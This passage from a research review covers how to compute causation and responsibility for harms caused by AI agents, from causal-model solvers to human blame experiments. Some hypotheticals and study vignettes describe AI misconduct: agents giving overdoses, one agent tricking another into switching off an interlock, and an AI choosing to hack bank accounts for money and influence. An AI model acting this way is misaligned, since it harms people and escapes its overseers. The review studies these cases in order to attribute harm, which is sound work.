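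Ibrahim and Pretschner also wrote a program that finds a cause with the highest degree of responsibility without being given candidates. It took 63 seconds on the model with 8,207 variables but ran out of memory on a more intricate one with 7,150. For the shattered bottle, it returned Suzy's rock hitting as the cause and did not include her throw. That result is correct, but applying a safety rule requires a verdict on what the agent did, so the designer should always name the agent's action as a candidate.

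All these programs require binary variables and known equations. A dose with five levels has to be split into several binary variables, with rules to stop two levels from being true at once. If the solver breaks those rules when it holds variables fixed, it will find "causes" in impossible situations.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Other methods use the shape of the causal graph. Reyd and colleagues start with the variables that directly determine the outcome, look for causes among them, then replace each cause with the variables that determine it and search again. In case 2, the injury depends directly on the agent's dose and the nurse's dose. Changing the agent's dose while holding the nurse's fixed removes the injury. Nothing in the model determines the agent's dose, so the search ends there.

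Each step covers only a few variables, as long as no variable depends directly on very many others. The method found every cause in a little over a second for the stolen master key with ten suspects, which takes 113 variables to model. Reyd and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the right causes when run without shortcuts. It also works when variables have more than two values.

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, work backwards in a different way, starting from "the outcome did not happen" and calculating which combinations of values are compatible with it. The program then tests a candidate by looking it up among these combinations instead of trying alternative values one by one. The method lists every cause, but the number of candidate sets can still grow exponentially, and in experiments on random binary models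 it was practical for up to 15 variables.

The backward search depends on an accurate graph. Reyd and colleagues tested this by removing and adding arrows in the graphs of 300 small random models. The method found the right set of causes in only 40% of models when up to one arrow was missing per variable, and in 14% when up to two were missing. Extra arrows did not harm the results, but they roughly doubled the typical number of runs. A modeller who is unsure whether one thing affects another should therefore draw the arrow.

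### Approximate search and its errors

If nobody knows the equations or the graph, a program can still search for causes with a simulator. Reyd and colleagues adapt beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage:

1. Change each variable by itself and run the simulator.
2. Record a cause wherever the outcome disappears.
3. Score the remaining candidates by how close they came to removing the outcome, and keep the best b.
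4. Extend each of these by changing or holding one more variable, then repeat.

Keeping more candidates (a larger b) makes the search more precise. On the random models, it found exactly the right causes 59% of the time with b = 4 and 83% of the time with b = 256. The designer has to supply the score. For the pump, it might be how far the drug in the patient's blood exceeds a safe level, so that the search extends changes that nearly prevent the injury. There is no general method for designing a good score, and a poor one leads the search away from the causes.

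The search can miss a cause, or report one with unnecessary members because it didn't find the smaller cause inside. Some shortcuts for combining it with the backward method can produce sets that do not remove the outcome, though one more run is enough to detect this last mistake.

For a safety rule, the errors of an approximate search are not equally serious. If the search finds that changing the agent's action while holding certain variables fixed removes the injury, anyone can repeat the run and confirm that the action was a cause. If the search finds nothing, the agent may still have caused the injury, so the result cannot clear it.

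Chance also causes errors, because an injury may occur in one run and not in the next. The program therefore has to repeat each run and apply a threshold for how rare the injury must become before a change counts as removing it. In models where each variable had a 10% chance of taking the wrong value, the program misjudged 24% of the changes it tried with a threshold of 15%, and 5% with a threshold of 30%. More runs do not correct for a badly chosen threshold, so the designer needs to know roughly how noisy the system is.

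### Deciding when to run the test

Running the causal test after every step a planner considers would waste computation, because most of those steps belong to plans it will abandon. Benninger's Sokoban experiments supported a quick count of bad facts during the search and a full check of finished plans. The agent should repeat the check if events differ from its prediction while it carries out the plan, for example if a nurse arrives unexpectedly.

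The planner can also skip the test when it predicts no injury. If the prediction is right, there is no injury whose cause needs to be found. When outcomes are uncertain, almost every plan carries some risk, so the planner should test only the possible futures in which somebody is hurt. If 20 out of 1,000 simulated futures end in injury, it runs 20 tests. A separate program should make the predictions, because an agent that underestimates danger would otherwise skip tests it should run.

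Running the but-for test first saves more time. Halpern's proof that every but-for cause passes all three versions means that a "yes" is final. Ibrahim and colleagues' program does this before it builds a formula. But a "no" settles little, and a designer who treated it as clearance would miss several kinds of harm:

| Harm | Why the but-for test misses it |
|---|---|
| The agent gives an overdose that the nurse would otherwise have given | The nurse's dose would have caused the same injury |
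| Two AI agents give an overdose at the same moment | Each one's dose is enough without the other's |
| One agent plans two overdoses, and the program skips one action at a time | The remaining dose still injures the patient |
| The car steers into the fence and injures Bob | Staying on course would have injured him more |

Such cases may be more common among machines than among people, because engineers build in backups. If a scheduler reissues any dose that is missing from the log, a patient injured by a dose would have been injured even if the agent had never sent the command. Under the but-for test, the agent would then never count as a cause of such an injury.

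The program can rule out some actions almost instantly, even in a large model, by following the arrows in the graph. If no route leads from an action to the injury, the action is not a cause or part of one under the modified definition. Only actions that have a route to a predicted injury but fail the but-for test need a solver.

The solver needs a time limit, and the designer has to decide what happens when it expires. Treating an unfinished test as a finding of "no harm" would give the agent a reason to prefer plans too complicated to check. A pump agent can usually wait for a person to review the plan. The car had eight seconds before the collision, and a single query on a model with 4,000 variables can take most of that time, so its designers would have to run the tests in advance and store the results.

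## Dividing responsibility among several agents

So far, the nurse has been a single variable that responds to the pump agent at most once. On a real ward, the agent, the nurse and other software act in turn for hours, and each adjusts to what the others have done. An early action then has part of its effect by changing other agents' later choices. A causal test must specify which of those choices to hold fixed, and a measure of responsibility must specify who is responsible for that part of the effect.

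### Causes among actions that depend on each other

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the causal test to settings with several agents. In these processes, the agents act step by step, and each sees only part of the situation. An agent chooses its actions based on its information state, which is the part of what it has seen and done that its policy takes into account. Noise variables represent chance. Once their values are fixed, equations determine the whole history, so the process is a structural causal model with the noise as its context.

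Two poisoning stories show why the older tests need changing. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, but the victim would have died even without that act, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The but-for test therefore returns a pair of causes, poisoning the water and later not poisoning it. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this odd result by holding the second choice fixed.

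It fails in the second story. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so all three Halpern–Pearl versions count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

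The 2022 definition works in three steps:

1. Find a set of actions that would have averted the outcome if we had set them all by hand, where no smaller part of the set would have been enough.
2. Count an action in the set as part of the cause if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the altered history.
3. Treat the other actions in the set as background conditions, which the authors call the contingency.

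In the first story, the assassin's second choice becomes part of the contingency, because the water would have been clean instead of poisoned. In the second, moving the poison to the water would have been enough to save the victim, so no minimal set also contains the antidote. The result for Case 2 is also correct. The set there consists of the agent's dose and the nurse's decision to give none, but only the agent's dose is the cause, because the nurse would have seen a different chart.

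Some old problems remain, such as the earlier example in which an officer withholds an order to shoot and a spy then shoots the victim. The victim would have lived if the officer had given the order and the obedient soldier had held fire, but neither change alone would have been enough. The officer's restraint therefore still counts as a cause of the death.

The paper also fixes a flaw in the degree of responsibility that lets an agent lower its score by being ready to try again. In the version for agents, the score is m/k, where k counts the actions in the cause and the contingency, and m counts the agent's own actions in the cause. An assassin scores 1/2 if he would have tried again and 1 if he would have given up. A pump agent programmed to reissue any missing dose would halve its score in the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingency actions out of k, so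 being ready to try again no longer lowers the score. Their score is also a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, with weights chosen by the designer. A cause that includes none of the agent's actions counts as 0.

The definitions were tested on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Two agents played two opponents, and for each game the agents failed to win, a program searched for sets of up to four changes that would have won it. Even a simple five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of causes, alternatives and contingencies. In games with six cards each, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In most of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two of the 12 actions as causes even though the agent would have had different information in the changed game, and the but-for test did so for at least three.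 Correcting such faults changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The results show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, but not that the new definition is right, because the paper that introduced it also proposed the conditions that the others violate.

### Searching a long history

That experiment tried every set of changes, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The program builds each set of changes by choosing a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either stopping or adding another change. It replays the history with those changes and scores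 the result by the responsibility it would assign to each agent, plus a rough measure of how close the team came to winning. It returns more often to promising branches and discards any branch that only adds changes to a set already known to change the outcome.

In Euchre with ten cards each, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while exhaustive search could take more than ten billion. In Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. In the full 13-card Goofspiel, which was harder, the search matched the best known lower bounds in 96% of runs.

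These results assume that the program is given the noise, including how the opponents would have reacted to different cards. Without this information, the program sampled ten contexts that fitted the observed game and averaged the answers. In more than 75% of runs, the largest error in any agent's degree of responsibility was at most 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computing would not reliably remove it, because contexts that fit the same game may give different answers.

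### Splitting one action's effect

Suppose an AI assistant recommends a treatment, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. Different advice might have saved the patient because it was better medicine, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates these two effects by comparing three histories. The first is what actually happened. In the second, the assistant gives the different advice and everyone responds to it. In the third, the assistant gives its actual advice and takes the same later actions as it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the second history. The difference in outcome between the third history and the first is the effect the different advice has through the clinician's actions.

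In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) extended this to account for the whole effect of one action. They used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which an AI recommends one of eight treatments each round and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. Of that effect, 45.6% would have come through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

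The separate effects through each agent do not add up to the effect through both. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the discrepancy reached 95%. The paper therefore divides the joint effect using the Shapley value, which gives shares that always add up to the total. It suggests that a clinician who could foresee the patient's reaction, but not the AI's, should bear 73.5% of the blame in the example instead of all of it. This seems fair to a clinician new to the software, but the reduction would be hard to justify if the clinician had worked with the same agent for months.

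The split has two weaknesses. First, it assumes noise monotonicity, which observed outcomes cannot confirm, because every such process has a model that satisfies the assumption and may also have others that give different counterfactuals. Second, it misses preemption. In case 2, the total effect of the agent's dose is 0, and the effects through the nurse and through the patient's body are also 0, so there is nothing to divide. Withholding the dose while the nurse does what she actually did would reveal the agent's contribution, but the formula whose parts add up to the total effect does not use that comparison.

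### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

An agent could also consider its expected share of responsibility before acting. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* presents a logic for this, called PATL-SR. A designer can use it to check statements such as "under these strategies, car 1's degree of responsibility for a crash at the next step is at most 0.1".

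The simplest example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. Suppose neither brakes. To divide responsibility, we fix the choice of some cars and let the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Cars held to "don't brake" | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
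|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley value averages what each car adds over the two possible orders:

- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' shares of responsibility add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because the crash could have happened even if both had braked. Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

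Each car then maximises

expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility matters. To see what this does, suppose a car gains one unit by not braking and cares about the crash only through its share of responsibility. A car that brakes has a share of 0. If λ is below about 1.6, neither car brakes. Between 1.6 and 12.5, only car 1 brakes, and the chance of a crash is 20%. Car 2's share for driving on is then just 0.08, so it brakes only when λ exceeds 12.5. A designer who wants both cars to brake has to set the weight by the car with the smallest share.

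Under this measure, neglect also lowers an agent's share of responsibility. If car 1's owner lets its brakes wear until they fail 60% of the time, car 1's share when neither car brakes falls from 0.64 to 0.32. The remedy, as with the doctor who had not read about a drug's side effects, is to compute the share from the abilities the agent should have had.

### Counting the safe moves left to others

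In traffic, doing nothing is not an option, since a stationary car affects other drivers as much as a moving one does. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore compare each road user's move with a prescribed one, which they call the *move de rigueur*. If everyone makes the prescribed move, nobody collides. The score of road user i towards road user j is

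(j's safe moves if i had made the prescribed move − j's actual safe moves) / j's safe moves if i had made the prescribed move

A score of 1 means i left j no safe move. Agent i is "assertive" towards j if the score is positive and "courteous" if it is negative.

In the first example, two agents share a lane, and the prescribed move for both is to stand still. Agent 2 has six safe moves if agent 1 stands still, and agent 1 has four if agent 2 stands still.

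| What they do | Agent 2's safe moves | Agent 1's score | Agent 1's safe moves | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move apart | 7 | −0.17 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Both move right | 5 | 0.17 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Move towards each other | 5 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.25 |

If the norm on the road were to keep moving right, agent 1's move in the second row would score 0 because it would follow the norm. An agent that follows the norm always scores 0, as with a default action in the definition of harm.

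Scores for individuals also fail under overdetermination. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so both score 0. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) replace the moves of a whole group at once, which reveals the two lost moves. Their program then ranks everyone who affected a given road user. The top tier holds those who narrowed that road user's options by themselves or as part of a smallest effective group. Lower tiers hold those whose moves made a difference only in combination with the tiers above. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adapts the score to continuous movement.

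The measure works better for the traffic example than for the ward. Suppose the nurse has ten commands, all harmless while the interlock is on. In case 5, the agent switches the interlock off, which makes one command dangerous, so the agent's score is (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1. That is low for an action that led to an injury, because the score depends on how many safe options the nurse lost and not on which command she was about to give.

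### Teams of language models

All these methods need equations or a simulator, and a team of language-model agents has neither. One agent might plan, another search the web and a third write code, coordinating by exchanging text. When the task fails, the developer has a log that may run to dozens of messages.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can identify the agent responsible for a failure by reading the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers gave a model the whole log at once, revealed it step by step, or had the model repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error.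 The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the labels also limit the test because they record what annotators thought a correction would have achieved.

The definition of a decisive error is also a but-for test. If two agents each make a mistake that is enough to make the task fail, as in case 3, correcting only one of them doesn't prevent the failure, so there is no decisive error.

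Other researchers change the run instead of only reading it. *AgenTracer* (2025) labels failures by replaying them with a corrected step and by planting errors in successful runs, then trains a small model on the results. *DoVer* (2025) edits a suspect message or plan and continues the run from there. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes. An edit that makes a failed run succeed is better evidence of who went wrong than a reader's opinion, but it may supply help that the original agent could not have given. If the edit contains the answer to the task, its success is weak evidence.

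### What a replay can establish

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same team of agents can fail on one run and succeed on the next with nothing changed. One successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. The developer has to continue the run many times from that step, both with the correction and without it.

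Suppose 60 of 100 continuations succeed with the correction and 40 of 100 succeed without it. The correction raises the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but this does not show that the original step caused the original failure. By the Tian–Pearl bounds, the chance that the correction would have prevented that failure lies anywhere between one third and 1. More continuations would make the two success rates more precise but would not determine where in that range the chance lies.

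If we keep the recorded random numbers and change an earlier step, we get a definite answer about what would have happened, but that answer can depend on how the program uses those numbers to choose among options. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several sets of equations can produce the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened. They choose Gumbel-max models, in which the program adds random noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. For software, at least, a developer can record the sampling method along with the random numbers and rerun exactly that system. But whether an agent caused the failure might then depend on a detail of the sampling code that nobody thought important.

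Some events cannot be replayed, such as an email being sent, a website changing or a nurse reacting to an alarm. The developer has to simulate them, so the verdict depends on how accurate the simulation is. Replaying with one step changed also misses causes when either of two steps would have produced the harm alone, because changing one does not prevent it. An agent may therefore be responsible even if the harm still occurs in the replay.

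### Responsibility from recorded provenance

Replays require more detailed records than most systems keep. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that systems record provenance as they run, meaning which component did what, on whose authority and with what information. Their main concern is harm from combinations. An agent may break a regulation by using several add-ons together, even if each add-on passed its own safety review.

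They define the causal contribution of a party p, such as a developer or a hospital, to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ without p's decisions)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. Foreseeability is judged by what an informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot reduce its share by failing to document its product. The parties' shares and a remainder add up to 1. The remainder falls on institutions such as regulators and certifiers if they could have closed the gap but did not.

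The formula brings back the but-for test, so in case 3 κ is 0 for both parties and all responsibility passes to the institutions, even if both parties foresaw everything. Under a further condition, nobody with a foreseeable contribution may escape responsibility, but this applies only when κ is above 0. The definition holds other conditions fixed "where meaningful", so in case 2 the agent's contribution is 1 if the nurse's inaction is held fixed and 0 if it is not. A designer could keep the proposal's records and replace κ with one of the tests that handle these cases.

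Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor that no one observes directly. They expect to approximate it from execution traces, records of tool use, permissions, replays and experiments that disable one component. They also report preliminary evidence that a system can estimate causal contributions during a run, before the damage is irreversible.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would avoid most of this calculation by holding responsible whoever accepts an input and acts on it. If a language model suggests a harmful command and the surrounding software executes it, the software and its owner are responsible. The rule is easy to apply to a log, and it gives every agent a reason to check what it receives. But if one agent tricked another into switching off the interlock, the rule would hold only the second agent responsible,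 while the causal tests count both as causes.

Even a complete log records only what happened and in what order, while every test of causation also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Burgess notes that even the order becomes contentious when an agent combines information from several sources, and the answer in case 2 depends on whether the nurse saw the agent's dose before deciding. Omissions are harder still because they leave no entry. In case 4 both the agent and the visitor stayed silent, so an investigator needs a separate list of who could have raised the alarm and whose job it was. If two agents communicate through a shared file that nobody logs, the causal graph lacks an arrow, and missing arrows often led Reyd and colleagues' backward search to the wrong causes. A hospital should therefore log what each agent did, could see and could do at every step, and keep that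 log where the agents cannot edit it.

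## Comparing the computed verdicts with human judgement

Even a complete log would not settle every dispute, because the causal tests sometimes give different verdicts on the same events. Researchers have mostly chosen between the tests by asking what people would say about examples such as Suzy's rock and the golf clubs. These judgements are reasonable evidence, because a rule against causing harm uses an ordinary word, and Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury. If something counts as a cause under a definition but almost nobody would call it one, the definition probably describes some other relation.

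Agreement with human judgement does not prove that a computed verdict is correct, though. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reports an objection by Glymour and others that theories of actual causation rest on intuitions about a very small share of the possible causal structures. People may also be biased, or say "cause" when they mean "blame", although they can distinguish the two. The paper also describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Each wound could have killed him, as in case 3, and the post-mortem listed all three as causes of death, but the inquest found that the police had fired lawfully. In experiments, people often distinguish cause from blame less clearly.

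### Testing the degree of responsibility

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first experiment to test Chockler and Halpern's formula for responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the person. Each of 69 participants counted triangles in complicated diagrams as part of a team with three computer players. Depending on the rule, the team won if the players' errors added up to no more than 6, if every player was within 2 of the right answer, or if at least one player was exactly right. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

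Here is a round that the team lost under the second rule, with the ratings that three theories predict:

| Theory | John (out by 4) | Toby (out by 3) | Mark (out by 2) | Kathy (out by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility × 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby were both too far out for either to have saved the round alone, so the but-for test gives everyone 0. Across participants, the median correlation with their ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. The degree of responsibility best fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants, and the size of the error best fitted those of the other 17.

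Participants considered the size of an error even when it didn't affect the result. They put more blame on a player who was out by 4 than on one who was out by 3, although both had missed the limit. The formula counts correcting either error as one change. In a follow-up described in Gerstenberg (2009), *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes*, people asked to reverse a result with the smallest possible change saw several small changes as closer to reality than one big one. This suggests that people would probably hold a pump agent more responsible for giving ten times the safe dose than for giving slightly too much, even if the injury were the same.

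The triangle game could not rule out a simpler explanation, that people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, used a cooking contest to distinguish between the two explanations. Four chefs each make one dish, and the team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one of two starters succeed. The table shows how much participants blamed the chef whose first starter failed. In the second experiment, the players clicked on a moving dot instead of cooking, but the structure was the same.

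| Dishes that succeeded | Formula | Equal shares | Blame, 83 students (7-point scale) | Blame, 61 students (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Second starter | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Main course | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Main course and dessert | 1 | 1/2 | not tested | 6.95 |

Equal sharing predicts the same blame in the second and third rows, since three chefs failed in each. But people blamed the chef less when the other starter succeeded, because a better first starter would then have added nothing. The formula correctly predicts this. It also predicts more blame when only the main course succeeds than when nothing does, but neither experiment found a reliable increase.

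A second mismatch led Zultan and colleagues to amend the formula. When every dish failed, participants blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the two starter chefs, although k is 2 for all four. There is only one way to make a starter decisive, which is to suppose that the main course and the dessert both succeeded. There are two ways to make the dessert decisive, because either starter will do. The amended formula counts every such route:

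k = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each route. The dessert chef has two routes of two changes, so k falls to 1 and the degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In a third experiment, with 40 people and a different team structure, the amended formula gave one player a responsibility of 0.6, another 1/2 and the remaining two 1/3. In the same order, mean blame was 19.3, 15.4 and about 13 out of 20. The original formula would have given the first two players equal responsibility.

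### Where the formula reverses people's judgement

Lagnado and colleagues found a larger discrepancy. They asked 40 people how critical a player was to the team before the game, and then how responsible the player was afterwards. People rated a player as highly critical if the team could not win without that player, and as less critical the more teammates could have done the job instead. The two ideas can pull in opposite directions when all four members of a team fail:

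| What the team needed | Degree of responsibility | Player's importance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One success out of four | 1 | 1/4 |
| Four successes out of four | 1/4 | 1 |

Under the formula, each player in the first row is four times as responsible as each player in the second row, but participants judged players in the second row to be more responsible.

The formula still explained part of people's judgement. When the team structure stayed the same, mean responsibility was 48 for a player two changes away from being decisive, 58 for one change, and 82 or 90 for players who were already decisive. The degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and a weighted combination of it and importance had a correlation of 0.90. Replacing the degree of responsibility with the but-for test in that combination gave 0.89, so the overall fit gives little reason to prefer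 either. Better evidence for the graded formula is that people gave substantial responsibility to players who would have none under the but-for test.

Preventing an injury in the hospital can have either structure. If several people hear the nurse make a mistake, any one of them can prevent the injury by speaking up, as in the first row. If eleven AI agents are each about to give an overdose, all eleven have to hold back, as in the second. The formula gives each witness a score of 1 and each agent a score of 1/11. If people judge injuries as they judged these games, they would spread responsibility among the witnesses but be less willing to spread it among the agents. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the games meant any harm, but it suggests that most people would think a threshold that clears all eleven agents is wrong.

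### Broken rules and omissions

People's causal judgements also depend heavily on who broke a rule. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) asked about two employees, Alice and Zoe, who log in to a system at the same time. When neither broke a rule, 81.5% of participants said both had caused the result. When Zoe violated company policy, 74 of 92 participants named Zoe alone, although Alice had acted the same way in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering can reproduce this pattern if it ranks obeying the policy as more normal than breaking it.

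Another result is harder to defend. In a version where the two acted one after the other and broke no rule, changing the outcome from neutral to bad raised the share of people who said neither was the cause from 9.9% to 37.3%. How bad an outcome is doesn't affect what caused it, so some participants probably took "Who caused this?" to mean "Who is to blame?"

Omissions raise the same difficulty. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared twelve offences, each committed either by an act or by a failure to act, and participants judged the omission less wrong in eleven of them. For euthanasia, they recommended an average of 15 months in prison for the act and 10 for the omission. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* cites evidence that such differences arise mainly because people think someone who acts causes the harm more than someone who lets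 it happen.

That explanation makes the moral judgement only as reliable as the causal one, and Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) give a reason to doubt the causal one in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*. They propose that people usually judge actions to be more causal than inactions because they readily imagine an action not happening but seldom imagine an inaction being replaced by an action. If so, the preference should reverse when something else would have been enough to cause the outcome, because imagining the action away then shows that it made no difference. In their experiment, people did judge inactions to be more causal in such overdetermined cases. A definition that matched both findings would be hard to defend as a safety rule, because it would treat inaction as a weaker cause than action in simple cases but a stronger one in overdetermined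 cases.

People also have to fill in facts that a causal model assumes. *Marbles in inaction* gives the example of a ball that went into the goal because a defender didn't block it. One could ask why the defender counts as the cause and not the goalkeeper, and whether the ball might have gone in even after a block. Under the equation for case 4, the alarm would have stopped the nurse. Someone who thinks nurses often ignore alarms may call the agent's silence a weaker cause without disagreeing about the definition.

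### Judging a person and an AI in the same chain

Carro and Lagnado tested how people divide causation between a user and an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In five studies of 50 to 160 participants from the UK and the US, people rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

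The second study varied who made the decisions. In one version, the user, Henry Brown, tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, he asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank. In a third, he mentions his political ambitions, and the AI decides by itself to seek money and influence. These are the mean ratings:

| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
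|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants gave the higher rating to whoever had chosen the crime. Letting the AI choose the method made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

The first row is the most informative for a theory of causation. Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so by their own estimates the two passed the but-for test about equally well. They still rated the user 20 points higher as a cause and 39 points higher for blame. Evidently, they considered more than whether the outcome depended on someone when judging causation.

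Part of the difference came from whether each party was a person or an AI. In the third study, an AI instructed a person, who carried out the hack. The person got a causal rating of 84 for following an explicit order to hack the bank, compared with 62 for an AI that followed the same order. When the party that carried out the hack had also chosen it, the ratings were 93 for a person and 80 for an AI. Swapping the labels "person" and "AI" leaves the equations unchanged, so no formal test in this field could produce these differences without extra information.

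Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to refuse an instruction. This is a poor reason to judge a system less harshly if its developer has told it to refuse, though it would be a sensible one for a simple tool. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to avoid severe harm even at a user's request, so a designer who copied these human ratings would build in an excuse that Anthropic has already ruled out.

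People rated the user who ordered the hack higher than the AI that performed it, although the AI was closer to the losses. Closeness seemed to matter mainly between parties of the same kind. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The tool scored 78 and the language model 69 when the AI side had chosen to hack, but their scores did not reliably differ when the user had ordered it.

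Splitting the AI system also lowered the causal rating of the user who asked only for money, from 51 when the story described one system to 25 when it described the same system as two components. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests lowered the user's rating too, but left the AI's largely unchanged. People's verdicts, like those of the formal definitions, can change when the same events are modelled differently. The comparison used separately recruited groups, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change.

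All five studies use versions of one story. Earlier research is mixed on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite work in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and a farming example in which people blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision.

### Language models as judges of causation

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested whether language models give the same causal verdicts as people. Their benchmark, HCR-Bench, contains 1,093 short stories with questions such as "Did X cause Y?", each with a yes-or-no answer. They also built HCR-Reasoner, which takes a model through three steps:

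1. List the events, whether each one happened, and in what order.
2. For each event, judge whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it was an actual cause, whether it broke a norm and whether anyone intended it.
3. Apply fixed rules to those judgements to get the answer.

| Model | Alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
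| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |

A coin toss would score 50%, and four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.8%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, had the lowest scores without help, so longer reasoning did not by itself bring a model closer to the human verdict.

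Most of the improvement came from the third step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63.7% to 58.8% when it only listed the events, rose to 60.9% when it also judged their properties, and reached 70.5% once it applied the rules. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception and scored best before applying the rules. Combining a language model with explicit theory therefore helped, at least for predicting what people will say.

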